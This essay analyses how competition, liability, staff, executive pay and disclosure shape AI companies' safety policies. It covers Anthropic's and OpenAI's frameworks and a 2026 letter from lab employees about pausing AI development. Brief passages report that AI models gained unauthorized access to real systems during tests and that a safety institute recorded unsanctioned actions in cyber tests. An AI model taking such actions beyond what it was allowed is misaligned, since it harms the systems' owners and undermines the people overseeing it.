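Anthropic's change of policy fits the race model but is a weak test of it, because the company never had to choose between pausing and breaking its promise. Six weeks after the change, it withheld Mythos Preview from the public, although the new policy didn't require that. There is also evidence that companies copy each other's caution. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one, and 11 companies in all have followed Anthropic's example.

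Anthropic had published three further revisions of the policy by May 26.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to lower its own requirements if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a dangerously capable model without comparable safeguards. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must acknowledge it publicly. The company must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and share information to prove it. Fortune (2025) noted that OpenAI had previously said it wouldn't release any model above "medium" risk.

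The requirement to keep safeguards stronger than the rival's limits a race to the bottom, but not by much. If safeguards could be scored from 0 to 100 and a rival released a similar model with a score of 30, OpenAI could drop from 80 to 31 and still meet the requirement. The condition about overall risk is stricter in principle, but OpenAI judges its own compliance, and it can more easily argue that its added risk is negligible when the rival has already caused a lot of danger.

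OpenAI has apparently never used the clause, and using it would require a public announcement. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the critic ailabwatch considered the 2025 version clearly better than the previous one but not much of a commitment, partly because it doesn't state how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). This time the announced changes made the rules stricter. OpenAI now required stronger evidence throughout training that a model was behaving as intended. It also required automatic monitoring whenever it gave a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol access to tools during training or testing.

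In 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. It put Astra at that level on September 1. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described some early guidelines for documenting safety during training and said the company was still working on a framework to codify them. So OpenAI seems to have built a Critical model before it finished writing the new rules.

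There was also a dispute about who would apply the rules. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI denied this and said the team remained, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

### The companies disagree about pausing

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to "support an international effort" to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development (The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it. The number of signers soon reached 1,224, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter (thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

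According to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), the letter's signers wanted the tools for a slowdown to exist in case one became necessary, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. They said no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure." Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, a game theory problem in which each side does better by defecting even though both would gain from cooperating.

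Companies that ask for rules may want to keep out competitors. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors suggest, more charitably, that a company may sincerely want a rule that binds everyone because it can't afford to follow that rule alone. The same company could have both motives.

In August, OpenAI and Anthropic took different positions on whether to slow down unilaterally. On August 14, Anthropic said that it didn't need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Four days later, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in training. Axios called this "a bit of a script flip", because Anthropic had usually been the more cautious of the two in public.

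Anthropic's position was at least consistent. In February it had given up its promise to pause alone, and in June it became the first leading AI company to call explicitly for a way to pause with everyone else. OpenAI's decision fits the race model less well, because it slowed down while its closest rival didn't. But the pause was short, and OpenAI released Astra in early September, so it may have expected the delay to set it back very little.

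The evidence available that summer didn't clearly support Anthropic's confidence. Its models had also gained unauthorized access to real systems during tests, after someone accidentally gave them an internet connection. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by the two companies' models in cyber tests. Most came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, and only two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A fair comparison would also have to account for how much the institute tested each model.

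OpenAI was under pressure from its own staff. Its head of ethics, its head of safety systems, its chief futurist and a former leader of its safety teams had recently left. It isn't clear that they all left over safety, but Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more researchers would have left if OpenAI hadn't paused. Losing researchers also slows a company down, so a short pause may have caused less delay than further departures would have.

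Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public. A listing adds investors who want growth, and some of Anthropic's existing investors already wanted Amodei to say less about the dangers of AI, though another told Axios that the warnings were credible. But listed companies must tell shareholders about serious risks and can be sued for hiding them, so a listing could improve or weaken safety.

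Politicians also pushed both for and against slowing down. US policymakers feared that slowing down would let China take the lead, as its open-weight models (which anyone can download) were catching up. On September 3, lawmakers behind three state AI laws called the recent incidents a "warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026). OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes pacing development through joint action by the companies and government measures that change their incentives, but leaves the details for later.

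### Executive pay

The people who make a company's decision may gain more from taking a risk than the company does. Suppose a chief executive holds options to buy shares at today's price of $100. If the company delays a product to test it, the share price stays at $100 and the options earn nothing. If it launches early, the price is equally likely to rise to $130 or fall to $50. The early launch is bad for shareholders because the average price is $90. But it is worth an average of $15 per option to the executive, who gains $30 if the price rises and loses nothing if it falls.

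Wowak, Mannor and Wowak found in 2015 that companies whose chief executives received more of their pay in stock options tended to have more product recalls, the study's measure of safety problems. The link was weaker for founders and long-serving chief executives, perhaps because they cared more about the company's reputation.

This doesn't prove that stock options cause unsafe products, because a board that wants its chief executive to take risks may both grant more options and approve riskier products. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of safety, since a careful company may recall a product that a careless one would leave on sale.

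### Waiting for a competitor to go first

A competitor's recall can make it easier for a company to admit its own problem. In a 2022 study, Mukherjee, Ball and colleagues examined more than 3,000 US car recalls from 1966 to 2013 and found that 73% came in clusters, lasting about 34 days on average. The company that started a cluster suffered a stock-market penalty up to 67% larger than those of the companies that followed.

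If issuing a recall after a competitor costs a carmaker $60 million in market value, going first could cost it about $100 million. A company that has found a defect could save about $40 million by waiting for another to go first, while its customers keep driving the defective cars. Some recalls would cluster even if no company waited, because carmakers buy parts from the same suppliers and one recall can prompt others to check their own cars.

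AI companies' disclosures in summer 2026 look a little like one of these clusters. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack in July, and Anthropic then said it had found that its own models had breached real systems. Meta reported similar behavior. OpenAI's disclosure may have had a good effect, since Anthropic might not have looked otherwise.

A competitor's recall can also lead a company to hurry. In a 2018 paper on medical devices, Ball, Macher and Stern found that companies submitted new products more slowly after their own recalls but faster after a competitor's. The company that gets a replacement approved first can win the competitor's customers.

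### Can liability go too far?

The threat of a lawsuit gives a company a financial reason to prevent harm to people who aren't its customers. In 1993, Viscusi and Moore found that manufacturers facing moderate liability costs spent more on developing products. At the average level, liability increased research spending relative to sales by about 15%, but at very high levels it reduced innovation.

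Around 1990, patients with failed jaw implants sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of Teflon for each one. The implant maker had gone bankrupt, so DuPont was an attractive target. DuPont won nearly all the cases but spent heavily on lawyers, and large suppliers stopped selling materials to makers of permanent implants. Galasso and Luo found in 2022 that implant patenting then fell by 36% relative to other medical devices. Congress limited the suppliers' liability in 1998.

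The 36% figure measures inventions, not patients' health, and some of the missing implants might have been dangerous. The case is also unusual because the suppliers earned so little from implants that almost any legal risk was too much. A company that depends on a product has more reason to make it safer than to abandon it.

Less liability can reduce innovation too. In an earlier study (2017), Galasso and Luo found that states that limited doctors' liability had fewer new medical device patents. Doctors who fear lawsuits less presumably have less reason to buy devices that prevent mistakes. The verdict against Tesla could therefore lead carmakers to limit driver assistance to suitable roads, develop better driver monitoring, or drop the feature. These studies can't show which is most likely.

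### Which way each pressure pushes

Most of these pressures have a usual direction, but any of them can reverse:

| Pressure | Usual effect | How it can do the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Favors the safer choice | A supplier or manufacturer abandons a useful product |
| Regulators | Favor the safer choice | A slow approval keeps an older, more dangerous system in use |
| Staff | Favor the safer choice | Researchers leave for a company that will let them move faster |
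| Reputation | Favors the safer choice | Managers hide a problem or wait for a competitor to admit one |
| Rivals | Favor the riskier choice | One company's safeguard becomes the standard that others have to match |
| Schedules | Favor the riskier choice | A regulator's deadline makes engineers finish a repair |
| Customers | Favor the riskier choice | Buyers pay more for a product they believe is safer |

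A decision can come under several pressures at once. In June 2026, users complained that Fable 5's safeguards were too strict, and within days the government forced Anthropic to take the model offline because officials thought the safeguards weren't strict enough.

Schedule pressure least often shifts in favor of the safer system, because a company usually sets its own deadlines around a sale or a competitor's launch. Customer pressure seems the easiest to shift, but customers can reward safety only if they can tell which system is safer. Car buyers can look up crash-test ratings, while people choosing between two AI systems mostly have to rely on the developers' own tests, which may measure different things.
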